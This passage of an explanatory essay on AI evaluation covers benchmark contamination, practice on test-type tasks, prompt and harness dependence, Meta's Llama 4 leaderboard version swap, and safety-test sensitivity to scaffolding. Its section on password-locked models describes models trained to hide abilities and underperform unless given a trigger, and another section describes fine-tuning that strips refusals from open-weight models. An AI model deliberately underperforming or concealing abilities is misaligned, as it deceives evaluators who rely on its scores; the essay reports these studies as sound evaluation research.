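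OpenAI then set GPT-5 to question three models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the official fix and up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have learned in training. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the official fix or exact wording for some problems, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could reproduce, so readers can't correct the scores or tell which model gained most from having seen the problems in training.

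The two faults make each other worse. A test that requires a function name missing from the problem description is nearly impossible for a model working from that description, but easy for one that has seen the fix. On such problems, the score mostly reflects whether the model has seen the fix. Epoch AI still publishes results on the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed".

A team that has its model's training data can check it directly for overlap with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of all 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check left out the reference answers, so it wouldn't catch a solution that appears in the training data without its question. This matters for benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, where release notes can give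 away part of a fix. Simpler checks miss more. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrased test items got past text matching, and other work on test material that reached models through datasets derived from a benchmark.

Outsiders can sometimes infer contamination from dates. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested GPT-3 models and several open ones on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. The models did better on the older datasets, even after an adjustment for difficulty. On classification tasks that couldn't have been in the training data, they rarely did significantly better than a rule that always picks the most common answer. These models are long out of date, but the method still works if the developer says when its data collection ended.

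### Practice on the same kind of task

Practising the type of question in a test can also raise a model's score, even if the model never sees the test's actual questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as malpractice. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choose a mixture of training text based on its effect on benchmark scores.

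They studied 56 base models, which have had the first large-scale training but no later instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Both were prominent between 2022 and 2024. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then start to mention this kind of practice. Models with more computation behind them score higher, so they allowed for that with the formula

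accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

where C is the computation used in the first training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave all 56 models the same extra training on relevant tasks. For MMLU this was about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training, as we'd expect if the newer ones had already received similar training.

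After the extra training, models trained with more computation still scored higher, and the formula fitted the scores even better than before, so the extra training had not erased every difference between the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also gave the extra training to copies of the older models. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led them. Training both groups further removed this lead too.

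Another experiment makes it less likely that the newer models were ahead because they had memorised test questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the software takes the answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the same questions were shown with all the options, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. If they had memorised the questions, they would probably have led in both formats.

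*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found something similar for mathematical reasoning. Developers have published many fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with reported scores averaging 27 points above the original's. Wang and Heckel gave the original and every fine-tuned version a short course of reinforcement learning on the test questions. They provided one worked example but otherwise withheld the correct answers, rewarding each model for the answer it gave most often. The average lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead, so practice can't account for every gain. The 27-point lead was calculated from scores in different papers, while the later scores come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so different settings may explain some of the change.

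A model trained on word problems does solve more of them, so someone who wants a model for word problems can rely on a 19-point lead. But the lead doesn't prove that newer models reason better in general, or that their developers have learned to get better performance from the same amount of computation.

### Training tied to one prompt or harness

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system built at PayPal that predicts how a proposed change to a product or policy will turn out. The system reads documents about the change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. One of its models, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, scored 73% with the system's usual prompt and 0% with a generic one. The weights, cases and scoring program were the same both times.

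The two scores come from only 11 cases, with eight correct answers under one prompt and none under the other. If the prompts were equally good, all eight differences would favor the same prompt less than 1% of the time (2 × ½⁸ ≈ 0.8%). The effect is very likely real, but its size is uncertain because each case shifts the score by about nine percentage points.

With the generic prompt, models gave answers such as "delay_release" and "rollback", which aren't on the list of five. The scoring program counts these answers as wrong, though a human reader might accept "delay_release" as "delay". The 0% therefore reflects a failure to use the required labels, and the model's judgement may have been no worse than before.

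Khedar and colleagues attribute the model's poor results with the generic prompt to fine-tuning, which taught it to answer in the form that one particular prompt calls for. Of the three models they tested with both prompts, this one did best with the usual prompt and worst with the generic one. However, the untuned Qwen3-32B also did far worse with the generic prompt than with the usual one, so fine-tuning can at most have increased an existing sensitivity to the prompt.

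They also ran a larger comparison on the full benchmark of 50 cases. With the usual prompt, which didn't define the five actions, the fine-tuned model scored 62%, significantly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 (46%), Claude Opus 4.8 (44%) and GPT-5.2 (38%). When they added definitions, the three commercial models rose to 80%, 68% and 66%, and the fine-tuned model rose to 78%, no longer significantly different from any of them. Khedar and colleagues say that the fine-tuned model had been fitted to the prompt, while the others had to guess what the actions meant. That can explain only part of its lead without definitions, since the untuned Qwen3-32B scored 56% with the usual prompt, also higher than all three commercial models.

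Training inside one harness could have a similar effect if the model adapts to particular tools and formats. But Li, Zhou and colleagues found that developers' own harnesses don't reliably get the best performance from their models. Evaluators who know which prompt or harness a model was trained with know what to vary, but they still have to run the test with and without it to find out how much it matters.

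### Testing one version and releasing another

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The launch text, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributes the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different one.

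LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A user's post is weak evidence for the exact rank, and the drop in rank doesn't show how many points separated the two versions, since many models may have nearly the same score.

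Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena didn't forbid customised models and that the tested model's name included the word "Experimental". But readers weren't told that the results didn't apply to the model they could download.

Meta had also tested other versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena let developers test unreleased models without publishing the results, so a developer could try several and release the one that scored best. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to be one where the error was favourable, so it is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

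To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of a small model twice. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the gap is consistent with chance. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by chance.

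The two sides disagree much more about how large the gain can be. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

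As a rough check, the repeated submission's margin of 21 points either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would typically score about two standard deviations too high by chance, or just over 20 points, and more votes would reduce this error. A gain of 100 points would require real differences in how much users like the versions.

LMArena says that helping developers find their best version is a good thing. That is a fair reply if the developer then releases that version, because users get the model that won, but Maverick's users didn't. Under LMArena's policy, updated in September 2025, the leaderboard lists only publicly available models, and a score from before release counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the gain from luck, but they remove the effect of a swapped version only if they are cast on the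 released weights. Singh and colleagues had warned that nothing guaranteed that the tested version matched the released one, and the policy doesn't describe a check for this.

Private tests also supply prompts that a developer can train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model several times on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the leaderboard. Raising that share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble the leaderboard. The model gained little on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena is defending its own leaderboard and most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete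 on it.

### Comparing training methods and comparing products

Whether a standard should fix the training procedure depends on what the test compares. Suppose a researcher claims that one training method is better than another. *The Animal-AI Environment* gives the example of one agent trained with the PPO algorithm on one set of lessons and another with Rainbow on a different set. If their success rates differ, the cause could be the algorithm, the lessons or the combination. To credit the algorithm, the researcher has to start both agents from the same model and give them the same data and amount of training.

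Even then, the answer may hold for only one starting model. Khedar and colleagues gave five open models the same fine-tuning on the same data, and tested each on the 50 cases before and after:

| Starting model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46% | 6% | −40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 50% | −4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 62% | +6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16% | 60% | +44 |
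| Gemma-3-27B-it | 36% | 50% | +14 |

Only the largest fall and the largest rise are statistically significant. A researcher would have recommended the method after trying it on Llama alone, but dropped it after trying it only on the smallest Qwen.

A company choosing between two finished models has no reason to want their training made equal, because better data and training are much of what it pays for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that retraining every model on the same data and computing budget would be infeasible and too expensive. A standard for testing products should therefore leave the training procedure to the developer. It can still require developers to report facts that change the meaning of a score, such as the exact checkpoint, the date when data collection ended, any known overlap with the benchmark, and any deliberate training on the benchmark's type of question.

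### When a result for one checkpoint can stand for another

Developers release models in several sizes and update them often, and testing every version in full is expensive. However, a result for one version may not hold for the rest of the family. Before fine-tuning, the three Qwen3 models in the table scored within 10 points of each other. Afterwards, their scores ranged from 6% to 62%. An evaluator who had tested only the largest would have concluded that the fine-tuning was harmless. The smallest gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read in 35 of the 50 cases and got three of the other 15 right, which is no better than guessing among five actions.

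Models with the same name and size can differ too. The experimental and released versions of Maverick differed, as did the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

Reusing a result is easiest to justify when two models have identical weights, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do. A mathematics score for one should hold for the other as long as the filters don't interfere. A result on dangerous requests wouldn't apply to both, because they have different safeguards.

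When the weights differ, an evaluator needs some evidence that the difference doesn't matter for the test. They can run part of the test on both checkpoints, including the tasks that the additional training is most likely to have affected. A small sample gives limited reassurance, because if two equally good models each answer 50 questions and get about half right, chance can produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, or somewhat less if both answer the same questions. Khedar and colleagues warn of their own results that finding no significant difference in 50 cases doesn't show that two models are equal.

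### What developers keep secret and what outsiders can detect

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their data and methods private. In *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, the commentator tairc proposes keeping some evidence confidential but letting authorised reviewers see it. The public report would say what evidence is restricted, why, who may see it and which parts of the claim depend on it. For example, a reviewer could compare a developer's training data with a benchmark and publish only the number of matches.

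Even training records might not reveal all contamination, because popular code and discussions of it exist in many copies and forms, and even a careful developer may not know everything its data contains. OpenAI noticed the contamination in GPT-5.2 when the model solved problems it shouldn't have been able to solve. Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, can prove that it has seen a problem, but a model that reproduces nothing may still have learned from the problem.

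Outsiders can often measure the effect of training without learning its details. They can test the released model, repeat a test with a different prompt or answer format, or write new questions of similar difficulty after the model's release. If the score drops sharply, the original score was a poor guide to how the model performs in other uses, whatever the cause. The developer also cannot have trained the model on questions written after its release. OpenAI recommends that experts write benchmarks privately for this reason, although it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

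These tests are less useful for explaining a score. A lower score on new questions could come from memorised answers, narrow practice or new questions that are harder than they look. Anyone who claims that a new training method improved a model's reasoning has to rule these out, and they need the training records to do so.

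## Should a model be fine-tuned before it is tested?

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can train it further, though they can't undo its earlier training. Fine-tuning every model on the same examples before a test makes up for differences in how much each was already trained on similar tasks. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't. In both cases the evaluator is testing a new checkpoint, so the score doesn't apply to the model that the developer released.

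### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to test the same skill. In earlier work on two benchmarks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used extra training to remove the advantage that some models had from practice. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether rankings would agree better if every model were given equal preparation for every test.

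They took 61 open models from six families, with up to about 14 billion weights each, and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They first tested each model as released. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned the model with five passes through up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples. They did this at three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the weights, and kept the version that scored best on a separate validation set. They ran the final test only on that version. This gave 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

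To compare two benchmarks' rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 afterwards, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. That share rose from 76% to 88% on average, so two benchmarks typically disagreed on about half as many pairs of models as before.

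Much of this agreement comes from differences in size. The smallest model had 70 million weights, and larger models tend to do better on everything once all the models have been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also raised τ within groups of similarly sized models, but only to between 0.28 and 0.70. The lowest value was for models with 7 to 8 billion weights, where two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of the pairs of models in opposite orders. Someone choosing between models of similar size can't rely on one benchmark's ranking to hold on another, even when the models have been fine-tuned equally. These figures are rough because the size groups are small, some perhaps with as few as five models.

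Rankings could also agree because the fine-tuning favoured the same models every time. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt have some evidence against this. They ranked the models, before fine-tuning them, by how well each predicted ordinary text from 2025. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78), so the fine-tuned rankings seem to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51. They also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

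They say the method measures a model's "potential" and recommend using it alongside ordinary testing, which is still the better guide to how a model performs as released.

### Finding abilities that prompts miss

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though the models could give better ones. Evaluators can't check whether fine-tuning reliably uncovers hidden abilities unless they already know what those abilities are, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid some on purpose.

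In a coding experiment, researchers trained a capable model with 7 billion weights to write good programs when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the poor programs of a much weaker model with 1 billion weights when it didn't. The score with the password gave them a known ceiling. They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. They repeated this for mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

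Models needed very little training when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, a single worked solution was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

Recovery was worse in several situations:

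- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its ceiling, however many demonstrations it saw.
- In explaining code mistakes, even good demonstrations left a large gap. The hidden skill had come from reinforcement learning, which worked better than imitating the reference explanations.
- With no demonstrations and only a reward for correct answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. In mathematics it did poorly when the locked model started out so weak that it rarely found a correct answer to reward.
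- Training on a subject outside the locked set did little to restore performance inside it.

This complicates safety testing, because good demonstrations are hardest to get for abilities beyond the testers' own. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their results with Llama suggest that such a test could miss some of the newer model's abilities.

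Abilities that are hidden for other reasons may also be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it by fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that abilities in password-locked models are too easy to recover for success on them to tell us much about harder cases. The 2024 experiments establish that fine-tuning can uncover an ability that ordinary prompts miss, but not that an ability is absent when fine-tuning fails to find it. Evaluators can still use a locked model to check their own procedure, since a procedure that misses an easily recovered ability is unlikely to find a better-hidden one.

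### What an open-weight model could become

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and money can retrain it, which may remove the released version's refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that risk testing should therefore cover changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned private versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

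In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned versions scored lower overall than o3, a model OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, they did about as well as o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High threshold in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

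Fine-tuning made much more difference in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one biology test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. In cybersecurity, the model hadn't refused before fine-tuning, and its small gain was within the margin of error.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models and found that it was at most slightly more capable in biology. They didn't fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably underestimates what those models could do with both. For OpenAI's purpose, this is a cautious choice, because it may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to the others, and the difference was still small. But these scores would be a poor way to rank open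 models by the harm they could do after retraining.

The study may also underestimate gpt-oss itself. The study's training dataset was fairly small and left out some relevant skills, its harnesses were simple, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try further large-scale training on text. Their scores are best read as what one well-equipped team achieved with mid-2025 methods. OpenAI also had an interest in the results, because it wanted to release the model.

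### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the training examples may have taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues discuss the same problem for prompts. A model that can translate French words when asked to imitate a professional translator already had that ability, but success with a French–English dictionary in the prompt doesn't show this, because the dictionary may have supplied the translations.

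The amount of fine-tuning data needed to raise a score can help show whether a model already had the ability. A model can't learn to program from one worked solution, so when a single example restores its coding performance, the ability must already have been there. It could learn a good deal from fifty thousand examples. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune on increasing amounts of data and record the score each time. A sharp rise after a few examples suggests a hidden ability, and a slow climb suggests learning. A slow climb can mislead, though, since the locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU to recover something they already had. It would help to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model gains as much, the tested model probably learned the ability from the data.

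It also helps to look at why a model fails before deciding what to train. Some failures, such as answering in the wrong format or asking for help from a person who isn't there, are weak evidence about ability, and a little training can fix them on almost any task. Confusion about a difficult technical concept is harder to fix. Other habits help on some tasks and hurt on others. Checking every step carefully, for example, can prevent mistakes but can also use up the budget. An evaluator can correct simple failures wherever they appear, even in the final test, but should try to fix other failures only on separate practice tasks and count any that remain in the final test.

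When someone claims that a released model can already do something, it matters whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or created it. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who can retrain an open model. It also doesn't matter in train-before-test, which gives every model the same training and compares how well they perform afterwards.

### Other objections

Fine-tuning results depend on the recipe, and the same recipe can help one model and harm another. When Khedar and colleagues gave five models the same fine-tuning, one lost 40 points and another gained 44. Train-before-test reduces this problem by using the best of three learning rates for each model, but a different training set or a larger budget could still change the ranking.

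Outsiders also can't fine-tune every closed model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt write that some commercial providers don't make it easy and blame them for this, but that doesn't help someone who wants to compare open and closed models today. A partial substitute is to put the same worked examples in every model's prompt. In their study, five examples per prompt raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the gain from fine-tuning. A developer can fine-tune its own closed model, but readers then have to trust its account of how hard it tried.

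Most people who use a model will never fine-tune it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* matches elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, to the skills and resources of the people the test is about. The techniques it lists include better prompts, tools, several attempts and more elaborate harnesses, but not fine-tuning. Even some of these are more than someone who only types questions into a chat window would use.

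### Would a little fine-tuning make prompts matter less?

Many examples of prompt sensitivity come from small changes in format, such as the labels on multiple-choice options. Fine-tuning a model on a moderate number of questions in the test's format should stop it from losing points for such reasons. If so, evaluators could then worry less about prompts.

This is plausible, but nobody can yet say in advance how much training a given model would need. Fine-tuning also wouldn't help people who can only send prompts through an API. They need to know how much their results depend on the wording of their prompts, which tests of a fine-tuned model can't measure.

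Rankings agree better after train-before-test, which is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to prompts. But equal practice could produce the same result without reducing any model's sensitivity. Khedar and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea, since their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B failed every case when a generic prompt replaced its training prompt. Training on varied prompts might work better, but an evaluator would still have to test the fine-tuned model with prompts left out of training.

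### Keeping the tuning data out of the test

Fine-tuning on test questions would contaminate the evaluation. Separate training and test sets aren't quite enough, because the evaluator also has to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. If they base these decisions on test scores, they will tend to pick a version whose score was inflated by luck.

Choosing the fine-tuned version with the best test score tends to inflate the reported score. Suppose an evaluator saves a version after each of five passes through the training data at three learning rates, and each of the 15 versions would get half the questions right on average. On a 500-question test, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the best of 15 independent scores would typically be almost 4 points too high. The real error would be smaller because the versions all answer the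 same questions, which makes their scores correlated. Using a third set of questions to choose the version avoids this error entirely.

In their cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues trained on easier challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also removed overlapping items and blocked websites that had published solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues separated their data further, using different problems for training the weak model, locking the strong one, recovering the ability, and measuring the result.

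A random split can still put near-copies, such as two bugs from the same piece of software, in both the training and test sets. In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to prevent such leaks and also to pay attention to differences between training and test items. These aims conflict to some extent, because training items that are too similar to the test items give away answers, and ones that are too different may not bring out the ability. If a model does much better on the training items than on the test items, it has probably overfitted.

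A report on a fine-tuned model needs to include at least the following:

| Fact | Why a reader needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data source and size | To judge whether the training could have taught the ability | Train-before-test used up to 50,000 examples from each benchmark's own training set |
| Method | Imitation and reinforcement learning fail in different cases | Greenblatt and colleagues tried both |
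| Compute | To judge who else could do the same | Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at another point gives another checkpoint | Train-before-test kept the version that scored best on validation questions |
| Separation of data | To rule out memorised answers and lucky choices | Wallace and colleagues used different challenges for training, stopping and final testing |
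| Score before fine-tuning | To see how much the training changed | Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss before and after |

### When to fix, vary or leave out fine-tuning

A fixed fine-tuning procedure suits someone choosing a model to adapt, such as a company that plans to train an open model on its own documents. Every model should get the same data, number of passes and rule for choosing settings. The evaluator should also use data close to the company's, because a ranking of similar-sized models on one benchmark may not hold on another, even when the models are fine-tuned the same way.

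If a claim is about the most someone could get a model to do, evaluators should test the model at several levels of fine-tuning, from none up to the most data and compute the relevant attacker could obtain, and should try more than one method. If the score is still rising at the highest level, it is only a lower bound. This applies most clearly to open-weight models. Developers have reason to do it for closed models too, because someone might steal the weights and because users may later find prompts that bring out abilities the developer's own prompts missed.

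Evaluators should not fine-tune models when comparing products that people will use as they are. They also should not do so when testing a released model's refusals, since fine-tuning can remove them. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model for another reason can still help readers who want to know how the released model performs by publishing the untuned score under that model's name and giving the fine-tuned version a different name.

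## Which details change the results of safety tests?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but much smaller changes, such as a new system prompt or answer format, can also alter its behaviour. Many safety tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for example whether it agrees with a user who is wrong or keeps to the limits of its task. In a capability test, an evaluator can search for the setup that produces the model's best performance, but these tests of behaviour have no equivalent setup to search for. If a model behaves well under one system prompt and badly under another, both results are accurate, and the evaluator has to decide which prompt is closer to how people will use the model.

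The three kinds of claim in OpenAI's playbook (capability, comparison and safeguards) don't cover tests for misalignment, and OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should run them. It notes that a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour to look for.

### One call or several

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same questions in four setups. The questions came from four sources:

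- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions
- a sycophancy test, 500 multiple-choice questions in which the user presses for a particular opinion
- XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 prompts that check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones

In the direct setup, the model answered in a single call. The other three setups were harnesses that could call the model several times. ReAct let the model reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. In the critic setup, a second copy of the model checked the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy could revise its answer once. Map-reduce split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call, and combined the answers in a final call.

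Across 60,112 answers, 75.9% counted as safe in the direct setup, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. The small effect of ReAct is unsurprising, because the harness called the model again only after a tool call, and about three-quarters of the runs had none.

TruthfulQA accounts for about 6 points of the 7.3-point drop in map-reduce, because it supplied about a third of the answers and its score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. BBQ scores fell by about 8 points, sycophancy scores barely changed, and scores on XSTest and OR-Bench rose. It is debatable whether a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, is a safety failure. Gringras had included TruthfulQA as a control, expecting the harness not to affect its scores.

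The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

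Opus leads Llama by 18 points in the direct setup but by less than 2 in map-reduce. DeepSeek goes from 3 points ahead of Llama to 13 behind. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, while the average across all models changed by only 0.4. The average effect poorly predicts the effect on a particular model, as is also true of the effects of harnesses on capability scores.

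Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. The map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when Opus is left out.

### How much the answer format explains

In map-reduce, the calls that answered parts of a question almost never saw the answer options, though the final call did. Gringras therefore ran a second experiment on the effect of the options, with five models and 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version:

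| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones. However, a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. Some results are also based on few questions, only 30 for TruthfulQA and 10 for facts about AI.

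These format effects can't explain the map-reduce losses by themselves. Models scored higher on TruthfulQA and BBQ without the answer options, so removing the options alone should have raised the scores. But each call in map-reduce also received only part of the question, and the final call had to match open-ended answers to the original options, and either step could have lost information.

The second experiment also included a harness that gave the whole question to three calls and combined their answers. It got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right, the same number as single calls, and 837 open-ended ones, compared with 843 for single calls. Extra calls alone made almost no difference, so the losses in map-reduce more likely come from how it splits a question and puts the answers back together.

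The choice of scorer can affect results as much as the choice of harness. Gringras rescored answers with a program that detects refusals by keywords. With those scores, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

### The same model under different instructions

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the general problem as

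B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of a deployed system, M the model's weights, S the surrounding system (such as prompts, memory and tools) and C the context of use. A test of M in one system can't tell us about B in another unless the difference between the systems doesn't matter.

A May 2026 study kept the model and the user's request the same and varied only the system prompt. One prompt set up a plain chatbot. Of the other three, one told the model to ask for missing information first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to add its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical requests under all four prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. Twelve of the requests left out something important.

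Two outside raters, who couldn't see the system prompts, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities, including how well the answer helped the user verify it. If the raters disagreed, the lower score counted. On the incomplete requests, the prompt about checking raised Claude's average verification score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every prompt. Llama averaged 1.25 with the plain prompt but only 0.50 with the prompt about checking, so it ranked first with the plain prompt and Claude ranked first with the prompt about checking.

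Each of these averages comes from 12 transcripts, and the variation in Llama's scores wasn't statistically significant. Claude's increase is too large and consistent to be luck, but the raters could probably guess the prompt when an answer listed its assumptions and ways to check them. Vishwarupe and colleagues also print a sample conversation, from outside the study, in which GPT-4o gets full marks with the same kind of prompt. GPT-4o can evidently follow such a prompt, so the finding of no effect may depend on the exact wording or requests. The study also measured only how helpful the answers were for checking, which matters for safe use but isn't a measure of harm.

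### Safeguards that are off, or that pass a request on

A refusal can count as a success in a safety test but as a failure in a capability test, as it did when gpt-oss scored zero in biology. OpenAI recommends that reports state whether refusals affected a result and, if so, in how many samples.

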